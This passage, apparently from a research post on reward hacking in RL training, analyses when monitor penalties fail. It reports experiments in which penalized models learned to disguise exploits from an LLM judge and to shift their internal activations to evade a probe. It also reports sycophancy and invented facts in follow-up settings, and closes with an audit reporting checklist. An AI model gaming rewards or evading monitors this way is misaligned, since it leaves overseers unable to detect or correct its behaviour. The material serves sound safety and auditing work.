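Even random errors make a penalty fail if the tasks are hard enough. Suppose the penalty equals the reward for success, the monitor is right with probability $a$ on every attempt, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$. In units of that reward, an exploit earns $1 - a$ on average, while an honest attempt earns $s - (1 - a)$. Honest work pays better only if

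$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The solve rate in these runs was typically 35% when hacking broke out, and at that rate more than about 83% of the monitor's flags have to be correct. On tasks the policy solves 5% of the time, 97.5% have to be correct. Open-ended training often uses tasks that hard, so it tends to need very accurate flags. A larger penalty makes exploits less valuable, but it also penalizes honest attempts more when they are wrongly flagged.

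The experiments with easier problems support the same conclusion. When Wong and colleagues added enough of them to raise the initial solve rate from 20% to 49%, hacking occurred in only 60% of unmonitored runs and began about 70 steps later on average. An engineer who holds back a family of tasks might therefore do better to replace it with easier versions than with equally hard tasks from elsewhere.

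### Learning to avoid the flag

The penalized models learned to avoid the monitors. Models penalized by the judge produced exploits with features that made them look legitimate. Models penalized by the probe first exploited its existing mistakes, and later their internal activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected the exploit. They learned this from the penalty alone, without direct access to the probe.

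Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more often but also came with more of this shift in the activations. At the strongest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping the attempts that a probe flagged prevented the shift, though some runs still hacked by exploiting the probe's existing mistakes. Dropping the attempts that the judge flagged had no benefit.

The most worrying result for an auditor is that even judges that took no part in training became less accurate. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. A judge kept out of the reward is therefore a poor held-out verifier if it sees the same evidence as the judge used in the reward.

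Wong and colleagues also tested a better design in two further settings, medical advice and short biographies, using more sensitive monitors, easier tasks and either a stronger judge or dropping with the probe. In the medical setting, sycophantic answers fell by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. For biographies, the improved judge removed the rise in invented facts, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method stopped hacking completely without reducing performance somewhat.

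All of this concerns one small model producing text, and nobody has repeated it with a robot and a success detector. It's still a good reason to base the response to a flag on how well someone has confirmed it. In the invented run, a claim that reviewers have rejected gets zero reward, because that only corrects its label. A claim flagged for disagreement goes to review and stays out of training in the meantime, without a penalty.

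### What a run should report

Published audits of AI agents suggest what an outsider needs to assess a report. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports on reward hacking state what they count, how they decide what is an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every attempt and people checked each counted exploit. The released audit data also list eleven borderline cases that the reviewers did not count, so readers who disagree can recount.

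For a run that trains on a learned success detector, the list would be:

- Precision in each round and each task family, from the random sample, with intervals and the number of reviews. Results from targeted samples belong in a separate column.
- The pass rate next to the estimated rate of real success.
- The detector's recall and false-positive rate on seeded tasks, and how those tasks differ from the self-proposed ones.
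- What evidence reviewers had that the detector lacked, how often they agreed, and the cases they couldn't decide.
- Every detector version and threshold, and the rounds each one covered.
- The triggers as written before the run, each time one fired, and what the engineer did about it.
- How many archived completions were re-judged and overturned, and how many later tasks had been built on them.
- The number of independent runs, including any that someone stopped or restarted.
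- Recordings and labels for a random sample of claimed completions from the final policy, so that someone else can repeat the review.
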